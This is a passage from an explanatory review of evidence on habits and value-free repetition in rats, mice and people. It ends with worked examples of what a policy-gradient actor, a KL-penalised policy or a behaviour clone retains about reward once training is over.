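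Turner and colleagues also ran a devaluation test with 24 intact rats. Each rat ate its fill of either sucrose pellets or grain pellets, then had ten minutes to poke the holes without reward. At first, all the rats poked less when they were full of sucrose, even those given extra training. The researchers then moved half of them to the version of the task that punished mistakes. After 15 more sessions, these 12 rats no longer showed a clear difference in poking between the two meals, while the other 12 still did.

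If this holds up, a whole sequence can lose its sensitivity to the reward at its end, the opposite of Ostlund's result in rats. But the evidence is borderline. The difference in the punished group just missed statistical significance (p = 0.07), and two of the five holes still showed a difference. The rats also gave up so quickly without food that the researchers had to count individual pokes instead of complete sequences.

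Practice alone doesn't seem to be enough to make a sequence habitual. Garr and Delamater (2019), in *Exploring the relationship between actions, habits, and automaticity*, trained rats on a sequence for either 20 or 60 days and found both groups equally goal-directed on their overall measure. In the five-hole task, the invariant sequence probably became habitual because it had become the only one that earned a reward.

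### Activity at the start and end of a routine

Recordings from the dorsolateral striatum also suggest that the brain groups practised actions. Smith and Graybiel describe experiments in which rats ran through a T-shaped maze, turning left or right according to a signal. Early in training, neurons in this region were active throughout the run. As the rats became faster and more practised, activity became concentrated at the beginning and end, and fewer neurons fired in between. When the experimenters removed or greatly reduced the rewards, the neurons went back to firing throughout the run. When the rewards returned, the start-and-end pattern came back almost fully formed.

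The dorsomedial striatum seems instead to track progress through a sequence. Vandaele, Ottenheimer and Janak (2021), in *Dorsomedial Striatal Activity Tracks Completion of Behavioral Sequences in Rats*, recorded activity there while rats made at least five lever presses in a row for a reward. The activity changed gradually from press to press, so the researchers could use it to tell how far through the sequence the rat was.

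If the brain selected a routine as a unit, one would expect markers at its start and end. But these markers don't show that the rat ignores everything in between. In the T-maze it couldn't, because it had to follow the signal at the junction. Smith and Graybiel also found that they could manipulate habits by switching neurons on or off with light, and concluded that the brain may monitor and control a habit while it runs, even one that looks automatic. That would be hard to reconcile with strictly open-loop execution, in which the animal ignores what it observes along the way.

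### The argument against value-free habits

Balleine and Dezfouli use Ostlund's experiment to argue that habits can't be value-free. They accept that a value-free account could explain how one press leads to the next, with the feel of each movement prompting the following one. But they say that if the sequence is a habit, it should be value-free too, and the sequences in Ostlund's experiment depended on the value of their outcomes.

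A defender of value-free repetition can accept the result. Balleine and Dezfouli call the sequences "clearly goal-directed", so the sequences aren't examples of habits that respond to value. A goal-directed controller could have chosen the sequence, and value-free links strengthened by practice could have led from one press to the next. This is close to Balleine and Dezfouli's model. The remaining disagreement is whether a habit can ever start without a planner choosing it.

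The argument from sequences doesn't settle the question for single actions, such as an overtrained rat's presses on its only lever. Balleine and Dezfouli answer that the rat has joined each press into a chunk with approaching the lever and visiting the tray. They also list being part of a chunk as one of four marks of a habit, along with speed, uniform movement and insensitivity to consequences. On that definition no single-action habit could count against them, so it matters whether the rat has actually formed the chunk they propose.

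The evidence on that is mixed:

- In *The Differential Effects of the Amount of Training on Sensitivity* (2021), mice with extensive training kept pressing for a devalued reward but cut down on checking the food cup and licking. If pressing and checking had formed one unit, they should have persisted together. The mice may also have checked the cup without pressing first, though, and those visits could account for the drop.
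- In *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning* (2017), rats were already grouping their presses into chunks after 16 sessions, when pressing still responded to devaluation. It no longer did after 31 sessions. It hadn't responded after two or eight sessions either, so insensitivity can come before much practice.
- The head-fixed mice of Manusky and colleagues formed a habit after seven days without being able to walk to a tray at all. They still had to lick up their drink, so a chunk of pressing and licking remains possible.

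In a better test of single-action habits, a signal just before the action would determine which action is right, so the action couldn't belong to a fixed sequence.

### A dopamine signal for repetition

*Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, by Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025), used a task of this kind. A thirsty mouse pokes its nose into a central port and hears a burst of overlapping tones. Water is available at a port on one side if most of the tones are low, and on the other if most are high, so a fixed chunk of "centre, then left" would be wrong half the time.

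The study looked for the action prediction error, a signal that the value-free account requires. This error is the term 1 − H in the account's learning rule, where 1 represents the action the animal took and H is how strongly it was already disposed to take it. The error shrinks as the habit grows and, unlike a reward prediction error, doesn't depend on reward.

Greenstreet and colleagues looked for this signal in the tail of the striatum, a region at the back that receives input from the auditory cortex. Temporarily silencing this region in expert mice impaired their choices, while silencing the dorsomedial striatum did not. Mice that lost the region before training learned more slowly and never got as good as the others. The same was true of mice that lost only the dopamine neurons supplying it.

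A fluorescent sensor showed when dopamine was released. In the ventral (lower) striatum, dopamine rose with reward, as many earlier studies had found. In the tail of the striatum, it followed movement, rising when the mouse turned towards the side opposite the recorded half of the brain. It did so even on trials without a sound, and playing the sounds to mice that were just wandering around had no significant effect.

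The signal also behaved like a prediction error. It shrank as the mice learned, and changes in their speed or turning angle couldn't explain most of the decline. It was smaller when the mouse had made the same choice the last time it heard the same sound. When the researchers replaced one of the familiar sounds with white noise that required the same turn, the turn was no longer predictable from the sound, and the signal grew again.

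To test whether the signal depended on value, the researchers sometimes tripled the water from 2 to 6 microlitres or left it out. For part of a session, they also made one port give three times as much water as the other. Dopamine in the ventral striatum responded to these changes, but dopamine in the tail of the striatum showed no significant response. The researchers had excluded eight mice whose recordings did respond to reward, because they thought the sensors had probably missed the tail. This exclusion could have produced the result, but they checked the sensor position in six of the eight mice, and all six sensors had missed the tail.

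They then used light to trigger extra dopamine on one side of the brain, just as the sound signalled a turn to the other side. Over a session, the mice became biased towards the turn that the dopamine had accompanied. The bias built up gradually and was no stronger on stimulated trials, so the dopamine seems to have made the mice learn to favour the turn instead of directly causing it. Triggering dopamine when the mouse reached a side port had no such effect. The mice also didn't prefer places where they received it, which suggests it wasn't working as a reward.

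The natural signal had a similar effect. After a larger burst of dopamine in the tail, a mouse was more likely to repeat its choice, and its next path to the port was more like the last one.

A mouse can't learn the task from this signal alone. In a simulation, an agent that learned only from action prediction errors kept choosing left and right at random, because it had only random choices to repeat. An agent that learned from reward prediction errors did learn the task, and an agent with both signals learned faster. Reward first made this last agent favour the correct side, and repetition then strengthened that preference. If the reward-trained tendencies faded once rewards became predictable, control passed to the repetition system without the kind of arbitration Daw and colleagues proposed.

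The mice followed the same course. Silencing neurons in the tail of the striatum had no significant effect early in training, but it had a consistent effect once a mouse was choosing correctly more than 65% of the time. Habits stored through repetition therefore still reflect value indirectly, because the animal mostly repeats actions it learned through reward.

This is the best direct evidence so far for value-free repetition, but it concerns a teaching signal, not yet a habit as defined by devaluation tests. Greenstreet and colleagues did not devalue the water and test whether the mice kept responding. In the institute's announcement of the study, Sainsbury Wellcome Centre's *Scientists discover new way the brain learns* (2025), group leader Marcus Stephenson-Jones calls the signal "a mechanism that we think is responsible for habits". The team was still testing whether habits need it,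 according to the announcement.

It is also unclear how far the result extends beyond the tail. Most lesion studies of habit concern the dorsolateral striatum, where dopamine also accompanies movement. Greenstreet and colleagues think this signal may be an action prediction error too, but they didn't test it. Dopamine in the tail also responds to threats. They saw both kinds of response in the same mice and suggest that two separate groups of dopamine neurons may be responsible.

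### Learning a policy without learning values

Reward can also shape behaviour without the animal storing a value, as in Thorndike's law of effect. In direct policy learning, a modern version of this idea, an animal becomes more or less likely to repeat an action depending on how well its last attempt went.

*Mesolimbic dopamine adapts the rate of learning from action* (Coddington, Lindo and Dudman, 2023) compared this with value learning in nine thirsty mice whose heads were held still. A tone played for half a second, and one second after it ended, a drop of sweetened water arrived regardless of what the mouse did. Over about 800 trials, the mice learned to collect the water faster, both by licking before it arrived and by reacting more quickly when it did.

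The researchers fitted a value-learning model and a policy-learning model, each with the same number of adjustable parameters, to each mouse's behaviour. The policy model used REINFORCE, an early policy-gradient algorithm, which changes the policy directly in the direction that improves performance. The policy model fitted better. Its log-likelihood (a measure of how probable a model makes the observed behaviour) was about 253 units higher on average.

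They also built a more detailed policy model in which dopamine has an unusual role. A performance error, which compares how quickly the mouse got the water with how quickly it expected to, determines the direction in which its behaviour changes. Dopamine sets the learning rate, and so determines how much the behaviour changes.

This led to the odd prediction that once a mouse regularly licks before the water comes, extra dopamine on trials with early licking should make it lick early less. By then the mouse is already close to its best performance, so trials with early licking will tend to go a little worse than expected, and trials without it a little better. The extra dopamine should magnify the shortfalls. If dopamine simply reinforced whatever the mouse had just done, the mouse should lick early more.

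Coddington and colleagues roughly doubled the natural dopamine response when the water arrived. Five mice that received the extra dopamine after licking early came to lick early less often, and six mice that received it only when they hadn't licked early came to do so more often. When the researchers repeated the first condition with much stronger and longer stimulation, early licking increased, as if dopamine were now signalling an error. Experiments that use strong stimulation may therefore misrepresent what dopamine normally does. This could also be true of the stimulation in the tail of the striatum, though the natural signal there also predicted repetition.

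The better fit is evidence for policy learning only over the value model that the researchers tried, and another value model might fit better. The task also didn't test habit, because the water came whether or not the mouse licked, and the researchers never devalued it.

Still, direct policy learning is a fourth possible account of the habit system. A rat that had learned to press this way would keep pressing in extinction after the outcome was devalued, like a rat with a cached value. Its pressing would also depend on how much reward the lever had produced in the past, which value-free repetition doesn't predict when the number of past presses is the same. But it would have no estimate of the lever's reward when it pressed.

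## Human experiments and models of human choice

Many experiments with people replace the single devaluation test with a game in which the options keep gaining and losing value, so researchers can check after every trial whether the player has taken account of the latest change. One popular game is the two-stage task, which Nathaniel Daw and colleagues introduced in 2011. Many researchers took its results as good evidence that people use cached values.

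### The two-stage task

Dezfouli and Balleine ran a version of the task with 15 people. Each trial started with a choice between two keys. The left key brought up slot machine A on 70% of trials and machine B on 30%, and the right key did the opposite. The player then pressed left or right again to play the machine. Each key on each machine paid out with a probability of either 0.7 or 0.2. These probabilities changed at random every few trials, so players had to keep working out which machine was worth reaching.

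Trials in which the less likely machine appears are the most informative. Suppose a player presses left, gets machine B against the odds, and wins there. A planner concludes that machine B is worth reaching and starts the next trial with the right key, which usually leads to it. A player who relies on cached values doesn't use knowledge of where the keys usually lead. The win raises the stored value of the left key, so this player presses left again.

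The cached-value account needs a small addition to make this prediction. Under the Q-learning rule, a win on the machine would change the value of the first press only after the player had visited that machine again. Models of the task therefore use part of the second-stage prediction error to update the first press's value immediately.

Cached values should make players more likely to repeat their first press after a win, whichever machine paid, which is a main effect of reward. Planning should make them more likely to repeat that press after a win on the machine it usually leads to, and to switch after a win on the other machine. This is an interaction between reward and machine. Daw's players showed both effects, and so did Dezfouli and Balleine's. The standard conclusion was that people mix cached values with planning.

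The 15 players also repeated their first press more often than not, whatever had happened on the previous trial. Value-free repetition predicts this tendency. Models of the task usually include it as a correction, not as part of how people learn.

### How planning with sequences looks like a cache

Now suppose that the player in the example chose "left, then right" as a single unit. The player presses left, then right, ignoring which machine appeared, and wins. The player learns that the whole sequence is rewarded. A planner who can choose sequences will therefore tend to choose this one again, and so will press left first.

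Cached values also predict this choice, but here the player has stored no value for the left key. A planner who sometimes chooses single presses and sometimes sequences will show both the main effect of reward and the interaction, so the first presses can't distinguish the two explanations.

The second key press can show whether a player is choosing each step separately or repeating a whole sequence. Suppose a player presses left, gets machine B, presses right and wins. On the next trial the player presses left again, but this time machine A appears. The win on machine B gave no information about the keys on machine A, so a player who chooses each step separately has no reason to prefer right, while a player who is repeating the sequence will press right anyway.

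Dezfouli and Balleine looked at trials where players reached a different machine than on the previous trial. Players tended to repeat their second press if the previous trial had paid and they had repeated their first press. Reward alone had no significant effect, so players weren't simply assuming that a key that paid on one machine would pay on the other. The pattern also held when the researchers looked only at trials that followed a rare transition. A simple count of past presses doesn't readily explain the pattern, because that count doesn't depend on whether the last trial paid.

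Reaction times supported the same conclusion. Balleine and Dezfouli report that after a win, second presses that completed the earlier sequence took under 379 milliseconds, while those that departed from it took over 437. The difference was not significant after a loss, so switching keys alone doesn't explain the delay.

The researchers also compared a family of models containing sequences with a family containing cached values, and found a probability of about 99% that the sequence family was better. Its advantage in fit was small, though. On a measure where 0 means no better than random choice, the best sequence model scored 0.30 and the best cached-value model 0.28. The results show that people used sequences, but Dezfouli and Balleine acknowledge that people could have used cached values as well.

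Balleine and Dezfouli later ran the task with rats, which had to discover its structure without instructions. They report that the rats at first behaved as if each trial had only one stage. If a rat pressed left, then right, and got food, it started the next trial with right, the press that had come just before the food. With more training, it started with left instead. In test sessions with rare transitions, the rats also tended to repeat the second press after a rewarded trial, as people did. A model that plans with action sequences again fitted the behavior better than one that mixes planning and cached values.

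### Separating stored values from sequences

Morris and Cushman noticed that action sequences can look like cached values only because every trial in the original task ends with either money or no money. A player who has just carried out "left, then right" without attending to the machine sees the money but has no reminder of where it came from.

They changed the rewards to between −5 and 5 points. Each of the four combinations of machine and key had its own final screen and its own payoff, which drifted over time. Suppose a player runs "left, then right", passes through machine B by chance and earns 4 points. The final screen shows that the points came from the right key on machine B. A planner can work out that "right, then right" is more likely to lead to that screen, even if the planner ignored the machine while running the sequence. Planning therefore favours switching the first press,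 with or without sequences, while a cached value still favours repeating it.

The researchers checked this reasoning by simulating 1,000 players of each kind. With two possible outcomes, planners who used action sequences showed a main effect of reward. With graded rewards, that effect disappeared for these planners but remained for players who partly used cached values.

In the first experiment, 96 people played 125 trials each. They were more likely to repeat their first press after a higher reward, whichever machine it came from. Each extra point increased that likelihood, so they weren't just sorting the outcomes into good and bad. They also showed the interaction expected from planning, and the pattern of second presses and reaction times that indicates sequences.

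Morris and Cushman ran a second experiment with 197 people to test the alternative explanation that some players had ignored the final screen and credited the points to the whole sequence. Either first press now had a 20% chance of leading to a red screen, where both keys earned the same number of points. Because left and right were equally likely to lead there, a planner had no reason to consider the red screen's points when choosing the first key.

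A higher payoff on the red screen made players more likely to repeat their first press, but not the whole sequence, which they tended to repeat only after the usual transitions. If they had been crediting points to whole sequences, they should have repeated the sequences after the red screen too. It seems that they chose sequences by planning and that cached values affected only their single presses.

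This is fairly good evidence that people use both, but some doubts remain. Some players may have believed that a key that had just led to the red screen was likely to do so again, in which case they were planning with a false belief. The researchers excluded 84 people who doubted either that both keys were equally likely to lead to the red screen or that both keys on the red screen paid the same, but others may have held such beliefs without saying so. The model fits were also inconsistent. In the first experiment, the best model let cached values influence the choice of sequences too, and a model without any sequences fit almost as well, but in the second, the best model was consistent with the conclusion that people plan their sequences. Morris and Cushman put more trust in the patterns of choice than in the model fits.

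The main effect of reward also doesn't show that the players stored an estimate of future reward. Direct policy learning would produce the same effect. Because the analysis looks back only one trial, an ordinary memory of that trial could produce it too.

### Working memory plus repetition

In most experiments on reward learning, someone who remembers that a key was rewarded last time behaves much like someone who learns cached values very quickly. Collins (2025), in *A habit and working memory model as an alternative account*, analysed a task designed to separate the two. Players see pictures one at a time and learn which of three keys is correct for each. A block contains two to six pictures, and each picture appears 10 to 15 times.

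People can keep the answers for two pictures in working memory, the small store of information a person actively holds in mind, and they make few mistakes. They learn more gradually when there are six pictures. Earlier models, including Collins's own, attributed this gradual learning to cached values.

Collins tested that assumption by looking at mistakes. Each picture has two wrong keys, and someone who learns from bad outcomes should avoid the one that has failed more often. People did this in blocks with few pictures. In four of the five data sets with six-picture blocks, this tendency had disappeared in those blocks. In two data sets, people's late mistakes in large blocks were more likely to be ones they had often made before.

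Models that combined working memory with cached values couldn't reproduce this, even when bad outcomes had no effect on the cached values. Working memory still contributes something in a block of six, so the simulated players kept avoiding their earlier mistakes. To cancel this effect, the slow process had to make people more likely to repeat those mistakes.

In the best model, the slow process strengthens the pairing between a picture and the key just pressed, whatever the feedback. It uses Miller and colleagues' rule for the habit strength H, including its action prediction error, but leaves the strengths of the other keys unchanged. In Collins's model, incorrect feedback can reduce the learning rate α, which makes the pairing grow more slowly but never weakens it.

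The model then combines the two processes:

probability of a key = w × (probability from memory) + (1 − w) × (probability from H)

The weight on memory, w, falls when a block contains more pictures than the person can hold in mind. If a person can hold three pictures in mind and w is 0.9 in a block of three, w drops to 0.45 in a block of six.

This model fitted best in all seven data sets, which covered 594 people, including children, older adults and patients with schizophrenia. In one data set, the feedback was sometimes misleading, so players had reason to combine outcomes from several trials. Even there, a process that strengthened pairings regardless of outcome fitted better than one that learned values.

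### Why the mixture resembles value learning

Repetition alone can't find the right choice, as in Greenstreet and colleagues' simulation. Working memory can, but it holds little and fades quickly. The combination works because working memory affects which choices people repeat.

Suppose memory leads someone to press the better of two keys on 14 of the first 20 trials. If both habit strengths start at 0 and α is 0.1, the better key ends with a strength of 0.77 and the other with 0.47. A researcher could easily mistake these numbers for estimates of reward, although the rule that produced them doesn't use rewards.

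Collins simulated this with two options, one rewarded with probability *p* and the other with probability 1 − *p*. Without memory, the repetition process chose the better option only half the time on average, whatever *p* was. When memory had half the weight, the repetition process came to favour the better option, and more strongly as the gap in reward probability grew, much as a value learner does. Most two-option tasks can't distinguish the repetition process from a value learner, because a player who avoids the wrong option also picks the right one. Collins could analyse mistakes because each picture had two wrong keys.

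The study doesn't rule out that people learn cached values. A model that combined memory, repetition and cached values could also reproduce the mistakes, although adding cached values didn't improve the fit. Collins notes that in other studies, when people choose again long after learning and without feedback, their choices look more like ordinary value learning. The task also involves no multi-step planning or devaluation, and each block lasts only a few minutes.

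A search through computer-written models also suggested a role for memory. Kasenberg, Castro and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning*, had a language model repeatedly rewrite short programs that predict a player's next choice. They kept the programs that predicted well, then simplified them. The team included Daw and Miller, whose earlier models represent the cached-value and value-free accounts of habit.

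In one of their data sets, people repeatedly chose among four keys that paid between 1 and 100 points. In the programs for this data set, the latest reward replaced the old value of the chosen key, and the values of the other keys drifted towards the average of recent rewards. A high reward on the last trial should therefore encourage repeating a choice, while high rewards further back should encourage switching, because they raise the values of the alternatives. The researchers found this pattern when they went back to the data. Standard value learning predicts that earlier rewards would also encourage repetition.

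Some programs also contained a tendency to repeat choices, which vanished after the player made a single different choice. In the data, too, one different choice after a long run of presses on one key removed the tendency to go back to it. Miller and colleagues' habit strengths, by contrast, take many contrary choices to reverse. Repetition over a few trials in a fast-changing game may therefore have a different cause from a habit built over weeks.

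### Repeating whole sequences

Other experiments test whether repetition strengthens a series of actions. Legler, Cuevas Rivera and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive computational model reveals repetition bias in a sequential decision-making task*, had 70 people move a character around a five-by-five grid. Players had six seconds to make four moves, collecting points along the way. They earned more the closer their total came to a target, which changed from trial to trial. The screen highlighted one default route, which was always worth the same number of points.

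The researchers gave each of the 36 possible routes a score, and the probability of choosing a route was proportional to that score:

score = (expected reward)^β × (starting count + number of times used)

Repetition matters more when the starting count is low. Using a route once doubles the second factor if the count starts at 1, but raises it by only 1% if the count starts at 100.

This model explained people's choices better than models without repetition, including one in which players had a fixed preference for the default route. The effect of repetition varied between people, from almost nothing to very strong.

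Players used the default route on 53% of trials in the first half and 55% in the second, a difference that just missed statistical significance (p = 0.055). The case for a growing repetition bias therefore depends mostly on the model. The model counts complete routes, so it combines value-free repetition with chunking.

Wagner and colleagues found a clearer effect by giving people far more practice and less time. Their 60 participants did 14 blocks of 480 trials over two days. On most trials, a target appeared in one of four places, and the participant had 600 milliseconds to press the matching key. The targets followed a repeating sequence of twelve positions in some blocks and a random order in the others. The researchers didn't tell participants about the sequence.

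Occasionally two targets appeared, and the participant could choose either. One was rewarded on 80% of trials and the other on 20%, and participants knew which positions were rewarded more often. In the repeating blocks, one of the two targets was also the next in the sequence. When the better target was next, people chose it more often than in random blocks and responded about 20 milliseconds faster. When the worse target was next, they chose the better one less often than in random blocks.

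Models with a repetition bias fitted the data better than models that used only reward. For half of the participants, there was substantial evidence that they relied less on the practised sequence when it conflicted with the better choice. This is hard to reconcile with strictly open-loop execution, because people were adjusting to what they saw partway through the sequence.

The effect is also modest. People chose the better target on about 85% of all two-target trials, so practice made some choices worse but did not determine choice overall. It isn't clear that they had learned a series of movements, either. The sequence determined where targets appeared as well as which keys people pressed, so some of the benefit could have come from anticipating where the next target would appear.

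### Policy compression

People may also repeat actions because it saves memory. Lai and Gershman (2024), in *Human decision making balances reward maximization and policy compression*, assume that responding differently to every situation takes information and that people can hold only a limited amount. They measure a policy's complexity as the number of bits of information the situation provides about the action. Someone who presses the same key in every situation has a policy with zero complexity.

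If people get as much reward as they can within such a limit, their best policy is:

π(a | s) ∝ exp[β × Q(s, a) + log P(a)]

Q(s, a) is the expected reward, as before, and P(a) is how often the person takes action *a* across all situations. The formula is the softmax rule plus a term that favours actions that are frequent overall. A person with little capacity has a low β, so this term matters more, but it makes hardly any difference for someone with enough capacity.

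Suppose three pictures appear equally often. The left key is correct for two of them and the right key for the third, and a correct press is worth 1. If β is 2, the policy that satisfies the formula presses left on about 72% of all trials. It presses left by mistake on 26% of trials with the third picture, compared with 12% under the ordinary softmax rule. But it presses left more reliably for the other two pictures, so both policies are correct on 88% of trials. The compressed policy needs about 0.39 bits and the ordinary one about 0.43.

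Lai and Gershman tested this with 200 people in three tasks that involved pressing keys in response to pictures. People's choices were biased towards the keys they pressed most often overall. The bias was stronger when several pictures shared the same correct key and when people had more to remember. Time pressure also increased the bias and made people's policies simpler. Models without compression, including one that combined working memory and cached values, couldn't explain these results.

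Compression can make behaviour look habitual. If an action is frequent across many situations and then loses its value in one of them, the P(a) term will still make it more likely there. But this bias is the same in every situation, whereas value-free repetition strengthens an action in the particular situation where the person took it. Collins tried adding compression to her models, and it didn't account for the mistakes. A general preference for a frequent key doesn't explain why people would repeat a particular mistake for a particular picture. Both effects could well exist.

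### The difficulty of producing habits in the laboratory

The most direct test in people would be to devalue an outcome after long training, as is done with rats. *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab*, by Stephan Nebe and colleagues, notes that only one laboratory study had produced a habit in people through overtraining. Two later studies with more participants failed to replicate the result.

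One possible reason is that laboratory training is usually short compared with the practice behind an everyday routine. Another is that devaluation is hard to miss when an experimenter announces that an outcome is now worthless. The announcement may prompt people to think about what they are doing, so that they can override a habit if they have enough time. Tight deadlines, such as the 600 milliseconds that Wagner and colleagues allowed, may reveal habits that do not show up in slower tests.

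Nebe and colleagues built two new tasks to separate repetition from value and trained people on them for several days. In one, they independently varied how often people chose an option and how much reward it gave. In the other, they gave no external reward and varied how often people made a response. People showed stronger habits for the choices they had made more often, which supports value-free repetition and suggests that a habit can form without external reward.

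The researchers also gave the same people four established tests: two devaluation tasks, a contingency degradation task and a version of the two-stage task. If all six tasks measured the same kind of habit, people who scored high on one should have tended to score high on the others. The researchers found no evidence of this, and scores on none of the tasks were related to people's reports of their everyday habits. The tasks could still involve the same process, because scores that vary a lot from one session to the next can fail to correlate even if it is shared.

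The lack of agreement weakens the human evidence for every account, because each relies on its own kind of task. The two-stage task may measure how people learn from reward, but earlier studies found at most small associations between its cached-value score and insensitivity to devaluation. Its constantly changing rewards may also discourage habits. The task is therefore weak evidence about whether cached values explain why people keep pursuing an outcome they no longer want. The chunks in that task are also short-lived, since players repeated a sequence mainly when it had just been rewarded.

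The training results from Nebe and colleagues are better evidence for value-free repetition. Participants practiced for several days, and the design separated repetition from reward. But those who formed stronger habits in the laboratory didn't report being more habitual in daily life.

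## What reward training leaves in a policy after its critic is removed

Developers choose an AI agent's learning rule, whereas researchers have to infer a rat's or a person's from behaviour. But knowing the rule isn't enough to determine what the finished agent contains. For a very simple policy, we can calculate how much of the critic's estimates the actor keeps after the critic is removed. For large networks, the answer is less clear.

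### Stored values and stored preferences

A Q-learning agent has no policy separate from its values. Its network outputs a value for each action, and the agent either takes the action with the highest value or draws one using the softmax rule. Developers have to deploy the values because the agent can't act without them. A frozen Q-learning agent therefore fits the cached-value account almost by definition. If the left button has given a reward of 1.0 and the right button 0.9, anyone can read values close to those numbers from the network's outputs.

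An actor outputs a logit for each action, and softmax turns these into probabilities. Logits needn't be in units of reward. Only the differences between them affect the probabilities, so adding 1,000 to every logit doesn't change the policy.

In *Is there Value in Reinforcement Learning?*, Fox and Loewenstein (2025) contrast the two kinds of agent by what they store. A value-based agent stores values and computes its policy from them whenever it acts, while a basic policy-gradient agent stores a policy and estimates values only when it updates that policy. Fox and Loewenstein call whichever of the two an agent doesn't store "volatile".

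### How value enters the actor's update

Suppose an actor faces a single situation and has a logit z(a) for each action. Its policy is:

π(a) = exp(z(a)) / Σ exp(z(b))

If Q(a) is the total reward the agent can expect after action *a*, its expected reward is J = Σ π(a) × Q(a). Training changes the logits in the direction that increases J. Raising z(a) slightly increases π(a) at the rate π(a) × (1 − π(a)), and decreases the probability of each other action *b* at the rate π(a) × π(b). Adding up the effects on J gives:

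∂J/∂z(a) = π(a) × [Q(a) − V]

V is the average of Q under the current policy, so the part in brackets is the advantage.

In practice the agent tries one action at a time. After it takes action *a* and estimates the advantage A, training makes these changes:

- for the action taken, z(a) ← z(a) + α × A × (1 − π(a))
- for every other action, z(b) ← z(b) + α × A × (0 − π(b))

Averaged over the actions the policy takes, these changes follow the gradient above. In a neural network, training adjusts the weights that produce the logits, and the general form is the policy-gradient theorem:

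∇J = average of A(s, a) × ∇ log π(a | s)

The theorem also holds with Q in place of A. Subtracting V from Q doesn't change the average update, because the action probabilities always sum to 1, but it makes individual updates less noisy.

Value enters the update only through A, a single number that sets how much the update raises or lowers the probability of the action taken. The other factor, which is 1 − π(a) for the action taken and 0 − π(b) for each other action b, has the same form as the action prediction error in Miller and colleagues' repetition rule. An actor's update is a kind of repetition weighted by how well the action turned out, and reward would have no effect on it if A were always 1.

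### Two buttons worth 1.0 and 0.9

Suppose the actor starts out pressing the left and right buttons equally often, and α is 0.1. The average reward is 0.95, so pressing left has an advantage of +0.05 and pressing right has an advantage of −0.05. A left press raises the left logit by 0.0025 and lowers the right one by the same amount. A right press has the same effect, because its negative advantage makes right less likely. Either way, the gap between the logits grows by 0.005.

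The gap keeps growing, but more and more slowly. Once the actor presses left 99% of the time, the average reward is 0.999 and another left press has an advantage of only 0.001. If every update follows the average gradient, the actor presses left 73% of the time after about 220 updates, 99% after about 5,400 and 99.9% after about 50,600. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) proves that the shortfall in reward shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of updates, which agrees with these figures.

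If the right button gave a reward of 0 instead of 0.9, the actor would pass through the same policies ten times as fast. The size of the reward difference affects how long training takes, but not which policy it converges to. A frozen actor that presses left 99% of the time could have had 5,400 updates with a reward difference of 0.1, or 540 with a difference of 1.0. In the limit, the actor always presses left, and its policy reflects only which button was better.

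### A penalty for leaving the reference policy

Developers who train language models with reward usually add a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, often the model as it was before reward training. The penalty is λ times the average of log(π(a) / π_ref(a)) over the actions the policy takes, where π is the policy being trained, π_ref is the reference policy, and λ sets the penalty's strength. This average is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

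With the penalty, each action in effect pays r(a) − λ × log(π(a) / π_ref(a)). The actor's probabilities stop changing when this net reward is the same for every action, since no action then has an advantage. Solving for the policy gives:

π(a) = π_ref(a) × exp(r(a) / λ) / Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Lai and Gershman's formula for policy compression has the same form, but its bias comes from how often the person takes each action overall.

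If the reference policy presses each button half the time and λ is 0.1, the odds of pressing left are exp(0.1 / 0.1), or about 2.72 to 1, so the actor settles at 73% left and 27% right. Both buttons then have a net reward of 0.962. Left gets 1.0 minus a penalty of 0.038, and right gets 0.9 plus a bonus of 0.062 because the actor presses it less often than the reference policy does.

Anyone who knows λ can now recover the reward difference from the policy. Multiplying λ by each button's log-ratio to the reference gives 0.038 for left and −0.062 for right, a difference of 0.1. Without λ, the difference is ambiguous, because a reward difference of 1.0 with λ at 1 would lead to the same 73%. The absolute rewards are still lost, because rewards of 5.0 and 4.9 would produce the same policy.

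With a uniform reference, the penalty amounts to a bonus for keeping choices random, which researchers call entropy regularisation. *Towards Principled, Practical Policy Gradient for Bandits and Tabular MDPs* notes that a constant bonus keeps the final policy from becoming deterministic. To reach the policy that earns the most reward, developers have to reduce the bonus to zero, which also removes the information about the size of the difference.

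The reference policy can also influence which button the trained actor prefers. Suppose the reference presses left 90% of the time and the rewards are reversed, so that right gives 1.0 and left gives 0.9. With λ at 0.1, the trained actor still presses left about 77% of the time. This lasting preference for the worse button comes from whatever produced the reference policy, which in a language model is mostly training on text.

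### Different training, same policy

Behaviour cloning can produce the 73% policy without any reward. Suppose a demonstrator presses left 73% of the time and a network learns to predict each press. Each training step raises the logit of the recorded button by α × (1 − π) and lowers the other by the same amount, which is the actor's update with A fixed at 1. On average, the left logit changes by α × (0.73 − π(left)), which reaches zero when the network also presses left 73% of the time.

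The clone has a target because it copies someone else's presses. If an actor learned from its own presses in the same way, the average change to its policy would be zero and its choices would drift, much as they did in Greenstreet and colleagues' simulation of an agent that learned only by repetition.

At least five kinds of training can lead to the same choices:

| Agent | Why it presses left 73% of the time | What its outputs preserve about reward |
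|---|---|---|
| Q-learning agent using softmax, with β at 10 | It has stored values of 1.0 and 0.9 | Both amounts |
| Actor without a penalty | Training stopped after about 220 updates | The difference multiplied by the amount of training |
| Actor with a penalty and a uniform reference | It has settled with λ at 0.1 | The difference divided by λ |
| Actor with a penalty and equal rewards | The reference already pressed left 73% of the time | Nothing beyond the reference's own preference |
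| Clone | The demonstrator pressed left 73% of the time | Whatever the demonstrator's choices reflected |

Someone who can only watch the frozen agents press buttons can't tell them apart. The same log-ratio calculation would give a reward difference of 0.1 for the clone, although the clone never received a reward. That figure is correct for the demonstrator if the demonstrator was itself a reward-trained actor, but meaningless if it chose buttons by rolling dice.

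More training would make some of them behave differently from each other. If the reward for the right button became 2.0, the Q-learning agent and the actors would shift towards that button once they had tried it, but the clone wouldn't change until its demonstrator did. Large networks trained in different ways might also behave differently in situations that didn't occur in any of their training, even if they behave the same everywhere else.

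### Where value information can remain

A policy's outputs don't show everything its network computes. How much of the critic's knowledge remains in that network depends partly on whether the critic was a separate network. If it was, removing it deletes all its weights, and the actor has received only the advantages from it. But the actor and critic often share a trunk, a set of layers that process the input before the network splits into two output layers, or heads.

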